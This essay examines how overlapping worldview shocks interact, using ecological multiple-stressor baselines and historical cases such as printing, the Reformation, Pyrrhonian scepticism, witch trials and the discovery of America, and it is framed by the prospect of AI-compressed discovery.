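# How societies absorb several worldview shocks at once, and what AI-compressed discovery implies

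## What a worldview shock is and how two can interact

A worldview shock is a discovery, idea or invention that undermines a belief that many of a society's other beliefs depend on. Examples include the claim that the earth moves around the sun, Charles Darwin's theory of evolution by natural selection, and the printing press. Several such shocks have overlapped, although historians often treat them one at a time. A European born in 1480 could have lived through the spread of printed books, the news of a continent unknown to ancient geographers, and the break-up of the Western church.

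It is an open question whether overlapping shocks worsen, soften or hardly affect one another. The question has some practical interest now because artificial intelligence might cause compression, in which changes that would once have taken decades or centuries arrive within years.

A worldview shock can be conceptual, starting from an idea or finding such as evolution, or technological, starting from a new tool or medium such as printing. This distinction concerns only the shock's origin, and it can blur. In *What are socially disruptive technologies?*, the philosopher Jeroen Hopster (2021) points out that ideas, tools and social problems are usually too interwoven for anyone to say exactly where a disruption began.

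### Three tests

A worldview shock has depth, reach and practical force.

A shock is deep when it challenges a belief that many others depend on. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) picture a society's concepts as a web and suggest that disturbances near the centre may destabilise the whole. They distinguish two ways this can happen: people may have to reassess what kinds of things exist, or they may stop agreeing on which sources deserve trust.

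The earth's position was a central belief of this kind. The literary historian Dennis Danielson explains in *The great Copernican cliché* (2001) that in Aristotle's physics, heavy things fall because the centre of the universe draws them. The earth sits at the centre because it consists of the heaviest element. If the earth were somewhere else, the fall of a stone would need a new explanation. Much religious imagery also depended on this arrangement, with heaven above and hell at the centre.

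A shock has reach if it affects people beyond specialists. A theorem that upsets every logician but nobody else has depth without reach. Hopster's related criterion, range, measures how many areas of life a technology affects (finance, medicine, war), whereas reach measures how many people are affected.

Practical force means that people cannot carry on as before, whatever they think of the new thing. A bishop who despised printed pamphlets still had a congregation that read them. Anderson, Hopster and Lundgren (2026) similarly write in *Defining socially disruptive technologies and reframing the ethical challenges they pose* that socially disruptive technologies make it harder for people to find their moral bearings and coordinate with one another.

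These are all matters of degree. Hopster lists seven criteria for social disruptiveness, but a technology can lack some of them and still qualify. The three tests here are stricter, because a candidate that scores near zero on any of them is better described as something else.

A disaster can disrupt a society without being a worldview shock. Hopster gives Covid-19 as an example of an enormous social disruption that technology did not trigger. It closed schools and borders, but most people's idea of what a disease is did not change. An ordinary discovery, such as another moon of Saturn, is not a worldview shock either, because it only adds an entry to a list that astronomers already keep.

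Useful inventions are the easiest to mistake for worldview shocks because their effects can be very large. Anti-lock brakes changed the car industry in the 1970s but made little difference to society. The floppy disk disrupted computer manufacturers without challenging any fundamental concept. Wastewater treatment is a more telling case from Hopster's paper because modern cities depend on it heavily, yet it sustains an existing way of life. The mechanical ventilator is harder to classify because it challenged the distinction between being dead and being alive, one of our most basic beliefs, but the difficulty has mostly affected doctors, courts and patients' families.

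### Freud's three blows

The classic list of worldview shocks comes from Sigmund Freud (1920), the founder of psychoanalysis, in *One of the difficulties of psycho-analysis*, the English version of a 1917 paper. Freud thought people disliked psychoanalysis more because of their feelings than because they had trouble understanding it. He argued that science had already wounded humanity's self-love twice, and that psychoanalysis was now doing it again.

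The cosmological blow came from Copernicus, who removed the earth from the central position that people had taken as a sign that they ruled the universe. The biological blow came from Darwin, who showed that humans descended from animals. Humans had denied that animals could reason and had claimed a divine descent for themselves. The psychological blow came from psychoanalysis, which taught that sexual impulses cannot be wholly tamed and that much of mental life is unconscious. Freud summed up these two claims as "the Ego is not master in its own house". He ranked this last blow the most painful, but he had an interest in doing so because his paper was a defence of psychoanalysis.

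Freud's account also includes versions of the tests of reach and practical force. Aristarchus of Samos had proposed in the third century BC that the earth moves round the sun, but Freud held that the wound came only when the idea "achieved general recognition". The philosopher Schopenhauer had anticipated the unconscious without meeting hostility comparable to that faced by psychoanalysis. Freud thought psychoanalysis provoked this hostility because its material "touches every individual personally" and forces people to face the matter.

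The first entry on the list is seriously weak as history. Before Copernicus, people thought of the centre of the universe as a lowly place. Danielson quotes the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, for whom things grow darker and more inert the nearer they lie to the centre, and the Renaissance humanist Pico, who called the earth the "excrementary and filthy parts of the lower world". Dante put Satan at the centre. Copernicus wrote that God had framed the world for our sake, and he had to describe the sun's new position in flattering terms because it had been the bottom of the universe. Danielson concludes that the story of humanity's dethronement is a later cliché. Physics Today's *The Copernican myths* likewise treats the idea that people opposed Copernicus out of injured pride as folklore.

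Copernicus still belongs on the list of worldview shocks, but the reason is how many other beliefs had to change once people accepted that the earth moves, rather than hurt pride.

Freud's list also leaves a good deal out:

- It has no inventions in it. Writing and printing changed how people think and whom they believe, and neither is a scientific result that wounds anyone's vanity.
- It has no place for shocks to trust, in which people lose confidence in the church, the ancients or the experts without learning anything new about their own importance.
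- It treats the blows singly, centuries or decades apart, and never asks whether one changed the force of another.

Freud did observe, however, that peoples with totemic traditions had never found it repugnant to trace their descent to an animal, which standard retellings tend to omit. The same finding could therefore be a blow to one society and already familiar to another. Hopster makes the same point about technologies, arguing that disruption depends on the society a technology enters and is never intrinsic to the technology.

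### How a society absorbs a shock

Absorption is the process by which a society reaches a stable way of living with a shock, whether or not it accepts the new idea. It can happen in several ways, which may differ between parts of the same society.

- People fit the new into old categories. The astronomer Tycho Brahe let the planets circle the sun, and kept the sun circling a motionless earth.
- They keep it in a separate compartment. Some sixteenth-century astronomers calculated with Copernicus's methods and went on teaching that the earth stands still.
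- They revise their beliefs. Schoolchildren now learn that the earth is a planet, and nobody's faith or livelihood hangs on the lesson.
- They divide into groups that live apart. The Old Order Amish of North America keep their own communities and refuse many of their neighbours' machines.
- The society breaks down. By the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp's account, steel axes from missionaries did this to the Yir Yoront of northern Australia, whose social order had depended on older men's control of stone ones.

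Strictly speaking, breakdown is a failure of absorption, but it belongs on the list because the process can end that way.

The list does not rank responses from stubborn to enlightened. Brahe's compromise was respectable science, since the observational evidence of the time supported it against Copernicus (Danielson and Graney, 2014). But a society can be blamed for under-reaction, a failure to revise beliefs or plans when a new truth calls for it. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes a possible current example, the habit of saying that only humans truly understand while the list of things that only humans can do keeps shrinking. A society that under-reacts may look calm, so calm alone is weak evidence that it has absorbed a shock well.

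Disruption also differs from harm. Anderson and colleagues argue that it is a burden in itself but may still contribute to moral progress.

### Measuring an interaction

Suppose that E stands for the amount of disruption a shock causes, on some agreed scale. The interaction between shocks A and B is then

I = E(A and B) − [E(A) + E(B)]

The sum in square brackets is the additive baseline, the disruption to expect if the two shocks had only their separate effects. The shocks are compounding if I is positive and buffering if it is negative.

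Suppose A alone causes 20 units of disruption and B alone causes 30, so the additive baseline is 50. A joint effect of 70 gives I = +20, which is compounding. A joint effect of 40 gives I = −10, which is buffering. Buffering means that the second shock added less disruption than it would have caused alone. Here the society is still worse off than with either shock alone, and people living through it might not notice any relief.

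Whether two shocks count as buffering or compounding each other depends on the baseline used to predict their combined effect. Suppose A alone unsettles 50% of a population and B alone unsettles 60%. Simple addition predicts that together they will unsettle 110%, which is impossible. If the risks are independent, B unsettles 60% and A unsettles half of the remaining 40%, for a total of 80%. With the effects written as proportions, this prediction is A + B − AB, or 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3. If a survey finds 90% unsettled, the result counts as buffering under simple addition, because it is below 110%, but as compounding under independence, because it is above 80%.

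Ecologists met this problem some time ago, because lakes, rivers and coasts rarely face only one stress at a time. *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors* (Dey and Koops, 2021) compared five baselines then in use and explained what each assumes about the individuals exposed. Three of these baselines apply directly to the example.

| Baseline | What it assumes | Prediction | An observed 90% is |
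|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | People sensitive to A tend to be insensitive to B | 110% | buffering |
| Independent risks | Sensitivity to A is unrelated to sensitivity to B | 80% | compounding |
| Stronger shock only | People sensitive to A are also sensitive to B | 60% | compounding |

Simple addition is the usual choice in ecology, but Dey and Koops knew of no empirical research that supports the assumption behind it. *Local stressors mask the effects of warming in freshwater ecosystems*, a study of warming combined with local damage such as pollution, supports the third row. It found that the stronger stress alone usually explained the joint result best.

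Another of the five baselines assumes that each individual has a fixed tolerance for stress, and that stresses of every kind draw on it. In one example from Dey and Koops, the first stress alone kills 30% and the second alone kills 11%. Simple addition predicts that the two together kill 41%, while the fixed-tolerance baseline predicts 78%. The figure is higher because both stresses draw on the same tolerance, not because either one changes the other. If people can take only so much change at once, the joint effect of several shocks should therefore be well above simple addition, even when the shocks are unconnected.

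Across 250,000 simulated cases, the highest and lowest of the five predictions were typically 44 percentage points apart. Dey and Koops also re-examined 121 real experiments and found that 54% of the joint effects fell within the range of the five baseline predictions, so some form of independent action could explain them. The best predictor of the joint effect was how strong each stress was by itself.

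For shocks to a society, the additive baseline is reasonable when the measure of disruption has no upper limit, such as a count of riots, but the independent-risks baseline is fairer when the measure is a share of the population. A claim that two shocks "made each other worse" means little unless its author states which baseline it uses.

### What ecologists found

The most cited attempt at a general answer is *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems* (Crain and colleagues, 2008), which reviewed 171 studies in which experimenters applied two or more stresses to marine and coastal life. The joint effect was additive in 26% of the studies, synergistic (compounding) in 36% and antagonistic (buffering) in 38%. Effects tended to be synergistic in single populations and antagonistic in whole communities.

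Adding a third stress changed the interaction significantly in two-thirds of cases and doubled the number of synergies. Crain and colleagues inferred that synergy may be common in nature, where more than two stresses almost always occur together. If something similar held for societies, case studies of two shocks would be a poor guide to how five interact.

Later work cast doubt on these percentages. In *Classifying ecosystem stressor interactions*, Burgess, Purves and colleagues (2021) analysed 545 interactions in freshwater communities. Most were additive when analysed individually, but the pooled result was antagonistic. The researchers then ran the same statistics on artificial data from model food chains whose true interactions they knew. With realistic amounts of measurement error, the method often missed interactions that were there. It could even report overall antagonism when synergies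 were among the most common interactions in the data. A finding of "no interaction" from noisy data is therefore weak evidence that there was none, and historical data on public disruption are noisier than data from freshwater experiments.

Stressors can affect how long a system takes to grow as well as the level it reaches. *Interactive effects of multiple stressors vary with consumer interactions* (Turschwell, Connolly and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a tropical seagrass meadow under heat and poor light. An unstressed meadow grew to about 80% of its maximum biomass in some 25 days. With either stress alone, it took more than twice as long and levelled off at about 60%. With both, it took over ten times as long and levelled off at about 25%. In the formula above, each stress alone lowers final biomass by 20 percentage points and the two together lower it by 55, so I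 = +15.

Someone who measured in the first 25 days would generally have found the opposite. Early on, the unstressed meadow grows so much faster that all the stressed ones look similarly small, so the interaction appears antagonistic. Later the unstressed meadow slows down because it begins to shade itself. The meadows under a single stress then catch up, but the one under both does not, and the interaction becomes synergistic even though the heat and light have not changed. When Turschwell and colleagues added an animal that grazes on the seagrass, the way the interaction changed over time also depended on the starting amounts of grass and grazers, and at some stress levels it switched type more than once.

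Experiments seldom run long enough to detect such reversals. *Studying interactions among anthropogenic stressors in freshwater ecosystems* (Orr, Macaulay and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 2,396 experiments and found that 79% took place in laboratories and 40% lasted less than a week.

The newest synthesis gives somewhat more reason to think joint effects can be predicted. In *Effects of Biodiversity Loss on Freshwater Ecosystem Functions*, Schäfer, Baikova and colleagues (2025) found that joint effects were largely predictable from the separate ones. For ecosystem functions such as the decay of leaves, they found antagonism in 14% of the cases they considered. But the same loss of species was associated with a greater loss of function when there were more stresses.

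These concepts help describe worldview shocks but provide no evidence about them. An ecologist can measure every term in the formula using four tanks, one with neither stress, one for each stress alone, and one with both. Nobody can rerun the sixteenth century without the printing press to see what the Reformation would have done by itself. Disruption also has no natural unit, so deaths, schisms and lost faith can't be added into a single value of E.

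The deeper difference is that people, unlike seagrass, interpret their shocks, and their interpretations can make two unrelated shocks interact. In bundling, people treat two separate shocks as one package, to be accepted or rejected together. In diversion, one shock draws attention and opposition away from another, which is a route to buffering. Bundling can work in either direction, because association with another idea can make a new idea more or less acceptable.

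### Three positions

People need time to learn and argue, and much of the change in a society's beliefs comes through generational replacement, as older people die and younger people with different views take their place. The speed of discovery may therefore be a difficulty in itself. The risk is asymmetric acceleration, in which discovery speeds up more than human learning, deliberation and institutions do.

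There are, then, three positions on what happens when several worldview shocks arrive together:

- Shocks compound, because each one damages the beliefs, authorities and institutions that people would have used to cope with the others.
- Shocks weaken one another, because attention and the energy for opposition are limited, and whatever one shock takes up is lost to the rest.
- Pace matters more than number, because a society can absorb a great many shocks if it has time between them, and may fail to absorb even a few that come too fast.

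## The case that shocks compound: printing, the Reformation and the revival of scepticism

The two centuries after 1450 offer the best historical case that worldview shocks compound. Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. In 1517 Martin Luther, a friar and professor at Wittenberg, circulated ninety-five theses against abuses in the church, and within a generation much of northern Europe had left it. In the 1560s two Latin editions made the works of Sextus Empiricus widely available. Sextus was an ancient Greek author who recommended suspending judgement on almost every question. By 1650 Europeans had fought a long series of religious wars and put tens of thousands of people on trial for witchcraft.

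Those who think these shocks made one another worse can point to two mechanisms. One is amplification, in which a new medium spreads a new idea further than it would otherwise have gone. The other is the loss of any agreed way to settle disputes, which can happen when one shock discredits an authority and another discredits its likely replacements.

### Hus without a press, Luther with one

About a century before Luther, a preacher in Prague named Jan Hus also condemned the sale of indulgences (remissions of the punishment due for sins), and the Council of Constance had him burned in 1415. His followers won control of most of Bohemia and defeated several crusades, but few people outside the Czech lands joined them.

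Germany had many printers when Luther wrote. By 1500, 60 of Europe's 100 largest cities had a press. Printers in Leipzig, Magdeburg, Nuremberg and Basel soon published Luther's theses, and between 1517 and 1520 his thirty publications sold more than 300,000 copies, according to Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2012). The typical pamphlet was about eight pages long, which made it cheap and easy to hide. Preachers took up the pamphlets' arguments in the pulpit, and pedlars called out the titles of illustrated sheets to people who could not read them.

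Carrying books overland was expensive and no copyright law prevented copying, so texts spread mainly by reprinting. A printer in the next city would get a copy and set it in type again. People who lived far from any press had much less access to cheap copies.

The contrast with Hus suggests that the press mattered, but the two cases also differ in other ways. Luther's prince protected him, for example, and the Ottoman threat preoccupied Emperor Charles V.

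Rubin tested the link by comparing cities instead of reformers. The data cover cities in central and western Europe with a known population by 1500, and record whether each had a press by 1500 and whether it was Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. They also include each city's size, whether it had a university or a bishop, and its distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate reform.

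In a simple comparison, cities with a press were somewhat less likely to turn Protestant, which counts against the theory. But printers set up near their customers, and the church was one of the largest, so presses clustered in big cities and bishops' seats, which had other reasons to stay Catholic.

To get round this problem, Rubin used distance from Mainz as an instrument, which is something that affects whether a city got a press but has no other influence on its religion. The first printers elsewhere were mostly Gutenberg's apprentices and business partners, and the alloy for casting type remained a trade secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz roughly in circles. Rubin first predicted each city's chance of having a press from its distance to Mainz and its other characteristics, then checked whether cities with a higher predicted chance became Protestant more often.

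The table shows how much a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant, in percentage points.

| Year | With ordinary controls | Using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear effect | 52.1 |
| 1560 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 11.0 | 28.7 |

These figures come from the working paper. The published article, Rubin (2014), reports an effect of at least 29 percentage points by 1600. The decline over the century makes sense if the press mattered most while Luther's ideas were new. Later, more cities had presses, the Catholic church had organised a response, and princes had more say in the outcome.

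The size of the effect depends heavily on using distance from Mainz as the instrument, which raises the estimate for 1530 from near zero to 52 points. When Rubin tried another statistical technique, the effect for 1600 disappeared. Distance from Mainz may also have influenced the Reformation in ways other than printing, since the city's archbishop was behind the sale of indulgences that provoked Luther's theses. But Rubin found that it does not predict which cities had bishops or governed themselves. The direction of the result therefore looks sound, but the exact figures are less reliable.

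A city with a press still needed a printer willing to print Luther. In *Media, markets and institutional change*, Dittmar and Seabold (2015) used data on all known books and pamphlets printed in German-speaking Europe between 1454 and 1600, and found that cities with more competing printers in 1517 went on to produce more Protestant material. The likely reason is commercial. Town councils gave printers steady work and at first opposed reform, so a town's only printer risked losing that work by printing Protestant texts, while a rival without council work could profit from the unmet demand. Few printers let their convictions interfere. The historian Andrew Pettegree writes that most would "cheerfully print for both sides", and the Erfurt printer Johan Knappe published both Luther and the papal bull condemning him.

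Competition might simply be a sign of an open-minded city, so Dittmar and Seabold also looked at what happened after a printer died. A death upset the arrangements between local firms and let newcomers in for reasons unrelated to theology, so they used these deaths to isolate the effect of competition. Cities with more competition and more exposure to Protestant ideas were also more likely to adopt Reformation laws. Competition mattered most where the city government had the least independence from a feudal lord. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) extended the work to business textbooks and again found that competition predicted what printers produced, so the pattern is not limited to religion.

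### The quarrel over the rule of faith

Amplification explains how the dispute spread, but not why nobody could end it. The medieval church had dealt with many disputes over doctrine by having a pope or a council rule on them. Luther rejected this procedure along with some of the rulings, and the argument then went round in a circle:

1. Two Christians disagree about a doctrine, such as whether people have free will in matters of salvation.
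2. The Catholic appeals to popes, councils and tradition. The Protestant answers that popes and councils have made mistakes, and appeals to scripture.
3. They now disagree about the rule of faith, the standard that decides what Christians should believe. To settle this they need some further standard.
4. If the Catholic defends the church's authority by quoting scripture, the argument relies on a private reading of scripture. If the Catholic defends it by quoting the church, the argument assumes what it is meant to prove.
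5. The Protestant is no better off. People read scripture differently, and an appeal to inner certainty fails when opponents are equally certain.

Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Renaissance Skepticism* traces it through the period's religious controversies. In *On Free Will* (1524) the Dutch scholar Erasmus argued that free will was too obscure a question for human beings to settle and that Christians should leave it to the church. Luther replied in *The Bondage of the Will* (1525) that a true Christian must have inner certainty about religion. The weakness of this reply was plain by 1529, when Luther and Zwingli met at Marburg and could not agree on what Christ meant by "This is my body", though both relied on scripture and were certain they were right.

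In the 1550s Sebastian Castellio, a reformer who opposed the execution of heretics, suggested a middle way between submitting to the church and claiming certainty. He thought people could reach reasonable conclusions through judgement and experience.

The ancient sceptics had worked out the same problem in general terms. Sextus belonged to the Pyrrhonian school. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) says its members had the skill of finding "for every argument an equal and opposing argument". Few people in western Europe could read Sextus until 1562, when the Calvinist printer Henri Estienne published a Latin translation of the *Outlines* of scepticism. In 1569 Estienne published a larger edition that included a second work, translated by Gentian Hervet, a Catholic opponent of the Reformation. These were the only editions in wide circulation that century.

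Neither translator wanted to undermine Christianity. Estienne hoped to cure scholars of too much reverence for philosophy, and thought dogmatists were more likely than sceptics to become atheists. Hervet hoped that Sextus would bring Protestants back to the church. He reasoned that if human faculties cannot judge divine matters, they should not be the test of religious truth, and it is more sensible to follow tradition. But a Protestant could reply that Hervet had also relied on human faculties to decide which church was the true one.

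The historian Richard Popkin drew a much larger claim from this episode in *The History of Scepticism*, first published in 1960. According to Popkin, the Reformation opened a dispute over how to judge religious truth, and the revival of Sextus then supplied arguments that applied to all kinds of knowledge. The French essayist Michel de Montaigne combined the two in the *Essays* of 1580 by directing Pyrrhonian arguments at all human understanding. Popkin called the outcome a "Pyrrhonian crisis", in which educated Europeans doubted whether people could know anything.

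If Popkin is right, the Reformation and the revival of scepticism compounded each other, together threatening the church's authority and every obvious substitute for it. Scepticism did little harm while the church's authority was secure. In 1520 Gianfrancesco Pico had even used it to defend Christianity, to argue that pagan philosophy was uncertain and revelation was not. And without Sextus, Catholics and Protestants disagreed about who had the truth but assumed that somebody did.

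Popkin's critics think he exaggerates how new and important Sextus was. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their case. Charles Schmitt showed in 1972 that many sixteenth-century scholars read Cicero's *Academica*, a source for a milder scepticism, though he conceded that Pyrrhonism had the greater influence. Luciano Floridi found that manuscripts of Sextus had been less obscure than Popkin supposed. Medieval philosophers had already asked, independently of Luther or Sextus, whether God might be deceiving us. Montaigne's longest sceptical essay also fits poorly with the idea of a sceptical crisis, since a Catholic princess probably requested it to help defend her faith against the Reformers.

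The dates are a more serious problem for treating Popkin's account as a case of compounding. The quarrel over the rule of faith was almost forty years old when Estienne's edition of Sextus appeared in 1562, the year the French wars of religion began. Catholics and Protestants had evidently reached deadlock without Pyrrhonism. Scepticism was also a deep shock with little reach, because few people read philosophy. It may have worsened an intellectual crisis, but it can hardly have caused much of the bloodshed.

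### Wars and witch trials

*Witch Trials* (Leeson and Russ, 2017) lists 424 battles in nine religious wars between 1522 and 1654, from a revolt of German knights to the civil wars in Britain. The worst of these conflicts, the Thirty Years' War, killed millions of people in central Europe. The Spanish Habsburgs also burned nearly 2,000 Protestants in the Low Countries between 1523 and 1555. Religion was seldom the only motive for the wars, so not all of these deaths can be attributed to the Reformation. The Dutch, for example, were also fighting to be free of Spanish rule.

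The witch trials are harder to explain. Most medieval Europeans believed in witches, but the church discouraged prosecuting them, and Pope Alexander IV issued a rule to that effect in 1258. But between about 1520 and 1700, European courts tried at least 80,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Sixty per cent of the accused were tried between 1560 and 1630.

Leeson and Russ attribute the trials to competition between churches. Where Catholics and Protestants competed for the same people, each side prosecuted witches to advertise its power to protect the public from the devil. Most of the accused belonged to the same church as their prosecutors, so the trials were not a covert way of attacking the rival church. But people did notice trials in rival territories. In 1628 Protestants in Wertheim asked their count to prosecute more witches, because Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg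 had begun to "uproot this weed". In Spain, Italy and Portugal, where the Catholic church had no serious rival, it could use its inquisitions against heretics and had little need of witch trials, and Portugal executed only seven witches.

To test the theory, Leeson and Russ collected records of 43,240 people tried in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850. They used the 424 battles to measure how strongly the churches were competing at a given time and place. Trials were more common when and where competition was stronger, while weather, income and the strength of the state mattered much less.

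The national totals fit the theory only loosely. Germany had the most battles and tried the most people. But Switzerland, with a population of about a million, tried almost 10,000 people and had only four battles. The Netherlands had 54 battles and tried 369 people. Spain and France tried people at about the same rate relative to population, but the records contain only one death in Spain and 1,663 in France. The loose fit may be partly because battles are a poor measure of rivalry in a country such as Switzerland, where churches could compete for decades without much fighting.

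*Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe* (Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that the hunts spread because printing spread a new theory of witchcraft. The theory's main source was the *Malleus Maleficarum* (Hammer of Witches), which the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published in 1487. Kramer described witches as conspirators in league with the devil, whereas earlier authorities had mostly seen them as ignorant villagers. The book also told secular judges how to investigate and convict witches, and endorsed torture. Printers issued fourteen editions by 1520 and another fifteen between 1574 and 1620.

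Doten-Snitker and colleagues followed 553 central European cities to see when each held its first witch trial. When the number of editions printers had recently issued was one standard deviation above average, the odds of a first trial were about 30% higher. The odds also rose if nearby cities had already held trials or if the city had good trade connections. But cities close to where the *Malleus* was printed were no more likely to hold trials than distant ones. Even though books travel, this counts somewhat against the theory that exposure to the book led to trials.

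The same study tested church competition using Leeson and Russ's own records of trials and battles, with mixed results. Religious conflict raised the odds of a first trial, but battles close to a city lowered them. The chronology gives some support to each side. The *Malleus* had been on sale for thirty years before Luther's protest, and the great wave of trials came only after 1560, which favours church competition. But competition alone does not explain why the churches competed by hunting witches, after centuries in which the clergy had shown so little interest in it.

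The two explanations might also be complementary, with printed manuals supplying the method and church rivalry the motive. That would be a clear case of compounding. To establish it, a researcher would have to show that the manuals had a larger effect where churches competed than where they did not. Neither study reports such a test.

Competition between churches also had better results. Dittmar and Meisenzahl's *Public Goods Institutions, Human Capital, and Growth* finds that the competition of ideas during the Reformation helped bring about laws that committed German cities to providing public services. Cities that adopted these laws went on to attract and produce more skilled people and to grow faster. Some of the period's disruption came from building institutions that people wanted to keep.

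### Printing as a stabilising force

Sixteenth-century Protestants were sure that printing helped their cause. They regarded it as a "divine gift", according to First Things' *The Typographical Reformation*. But printing can also help a church settle doctrine and keep it settled, which is the main objection to treating print simply as an amplifier of conflict.

The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein supplied the theory in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). Scribes introduced new mistakes with each copy, so a text tended to get worse the more it was copied. A printer could produce hundreds of nearly identical copies and correct the errors in the next edition. This property, which Eisenstein called fixity, allowed scholars in different cities to discuss the same page and knowledge to accumulate instead of decaying.

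Churches used printing to standardize their teaching. Luther published two catechisms (summaries of doctrine in question-and-answer form) in 1529, after finding that many country people knew almost nothing about their religion. The Catholic church issued a catechism for parish priests in 1566 and a standard book for the Mass in 1570. Lutherans, who had quarrelled among themselves since Luther's death, collected their agreed statements of belief in the *Book of Concord* in 1580. Children in a Saxon village probably received more uniform religious teaching in 1600 than in 1500.

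Adrian Johns disputed Eisenstein's account in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). Early printed books were often unreliable, and piracy was common. In 1590 Pope Sixtus V issued an official Latin Bible so faulty that the church withdrew it within months and replaced it in 1592. A London Bible of 1631 omitted the "not" from the commandment against adultery. Johns argued that the fixity of printed texts came from people rather than from the press itself. They created it through trade customs, registers, licensing and the reputations of particular printers, and readers had to learn whom to believe. Manuscript copying also continued for well over a century after printing began.

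If Johns is right that fixity depended on institutions, and these took decades to build, then printing would have been most disruptive in its early years and stabilising only later. The record fits this fairly well, since most of the standard texts date from after 1560, when pamphlets had already had their effect.

The stability was also limited. Each church used print to make its own members' beliefs more uniform, which probably made the differences between churches sharper and more durable. A family that had mixed old and new practices in 1530 would have found this much harder in 1580, when both sides had printed lists of what a member must believe. Stable texts could also do harm. The *Malleus*, which had fixity in Eisenstein's sense, gave magistrates in many cities the same definition of a witch and the same procedure for convicting one.

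### Division of territory and moderate scepticism

Europeans eventually contained the conflict without deciding who was right. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 allowed each prince in the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation that covered most of central Europe, to choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his whole territory. It did not cover Calvinists, and both sides exploited its ambiguities. In some ways it made matters worse. Leeson and Russ point out that a prince could now gain ground for a church by converting a neighbour, which gave both sides a reason to keep competing.

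The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, removed most of that incentive. It returned each territory of the Empire to the religion it had on 1 January 1624, the "normal year", and required it to keep that religion even if its prince later converted. Religious minorities kept the rights they had held on that date, and those who had held none gained the right to worship at home. Because territories could no longer change religion, neither church had much to gain from competing further in the Empire. Witch trials declined at about the same time, as Leeson and Russ's theory predicts, although the end of a devastating war might have reduced them anyway.

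Catholics and Protestants in the Holy Roman Empire absorbed the shock by living apart. The Peace of Augsburg came 38 years after Luther's theses, and the Peace of Westphalia came 131 years after them, or about five generations. France was less successful with a different approach. The Edict of Nantes allowed Protestants to worship in a Catholic kingdom from 1598, but Louis XIV revoked it in 1685 and many Protestants fled.

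Philosophers took a similar approach to knowledge. In 1625 the French friar Marin Mersenne granted that nobody could completely refute the sceptics, but replied that people could still measure, calculate and predict, and that this was enough to work with. His friend Pierre Gassendi held much the same view. Popkin called this position mitigated scepticism and thought it helped form the outlook of modern science. Its followers gave up certainty about the real nature of things and settled for well-supported opinion, much as Castellio had proposed for religion about seventy years earlier. This view was respectable in England by 1690, when John Locke published *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, nearly 130 years after Estienne's edition.

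Moderate scepticism is a reason to doubt that Popkin's crisis is a case of compounding, because in the long run doubt may have reduced the damage that religious certainty was doing. People who think predestination is beyond human understanding have less reason to go to war over it. But it would be hard to prove that this made much difference, because exhausted armies and empty treasuries already gave most of the diplomats at Westphalia enough reason to make peace.

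### Amplification and disruption

Testing whether shocks compound requires some idea of what each would have done alone, which we can roughly approximate from history. Europe had printing without the Reformation from about 1455 to 1517. Printers produced nearly eight million books by 1500, most of them religious works in Latin, and the church remained united. Bohemia had a religious revolt without printing after 1415, which led to some fifteen years of war and a lasting local church. Together, printing and religious revolt permanently divided western Christianity and led to more than a century of intermittent war. On this crude comparison, their joint effect looks much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

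Between Hus and Luther, princes had also become more powerful and more townspeople could read, which weakens the comparison. Outcomes also varied widely among places that had both printing and Protestant ideas. Venice was one of Europe's greatest printing centres, and Luther's books circulated there, but the authorities suppressed the movement and the city stayed Catholic. Printing made it easier to spread a revolt, but a revolt's success depended a good deal on whether rulers were willing to stop it.

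Rubin's study avoids many of these problems by comparing cities within the same period, but it measures only whether a city became Protestant. No city could have done so without the Reformation, however many presses it had. On this measure, the interaction between printing and the Reformation must therefore be positive if presses helped at all.

Conversion also differs from disruption. Some city councils introduced the Reformation in an orderly way and kept the peace afterwards, while divided places that never fully converted could suffer for decades. If printing helped some cities reach a quick and decisive result, it may even have reduced disruption there. A study of disruption would have to compare riots, expulsions and executions in cities with and without presses, which neither Rubin nor Dittmar and Seabold set out to do.

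There is good evidence that printing helped the Reformation spread. It is reasonable to infer that the two shocks compounded across Europe, because a revolt confined to a few German territories could not have caused wars in France, the Netherlands and Britain. But that inference rests on the geography of the wars and the comparison with Hus, and the city-level estimates do not measure how large the compounding effect was. The case for scepticism as a third compounding shock is much weaker, because the deadlock came before the revival of Sextus and the most influential sceptics urged people to be less sure of themselves.

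## The case that shocks weaken one another: America, the Ottoman threat and limited attention

In the fifty years after 1492, Europeans learned of a continent that no ancient author had described, saw their church split, and watched an Ottoman army reach Vienna. In some respects, these shocks seem to have weakened one another instead of making one another worse. The news of America disturbed European ideas surprisingly little, and Christian rulers fought one another less when the Ottomans were advancing.

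Three mechanisms could make shocks weaken one another. People may assimilate a discovery by describing it in terms they already have, before it can upset anything. Rivals who face a common threat may put their quarrel aside. And people may have too little attention to be upset by several things at once.

### America in the ancient books

At the end of the 1960s John Elliott, a historian of Spain, gave a series of lectures in Belfast on how the discovery of America had affected Europe. He recalled in the Rothermere American Institute's *Sir John Elliott interview* (2013) that many scholars had studied Europe's effect on America, but far fewer had studied America's effect on Europe. The lectures became Elliott's short book *The old world and the new 1492-1650* (1992), first published in 1970.

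Elliott concluded that America's effect on European thought was slow and slight. The historian Peter Linehan (1971) summarised the evidence in a review: sixteenth-century writers gave Columbus little space, their picture of the world hardly changed, and many of the most perceptive reports from the Americas stayed unpublished for centuries. In 1524 a native of Córdoba remarked that his city, long at the ends of the earth, was now at its centre, but the idea had little influence.

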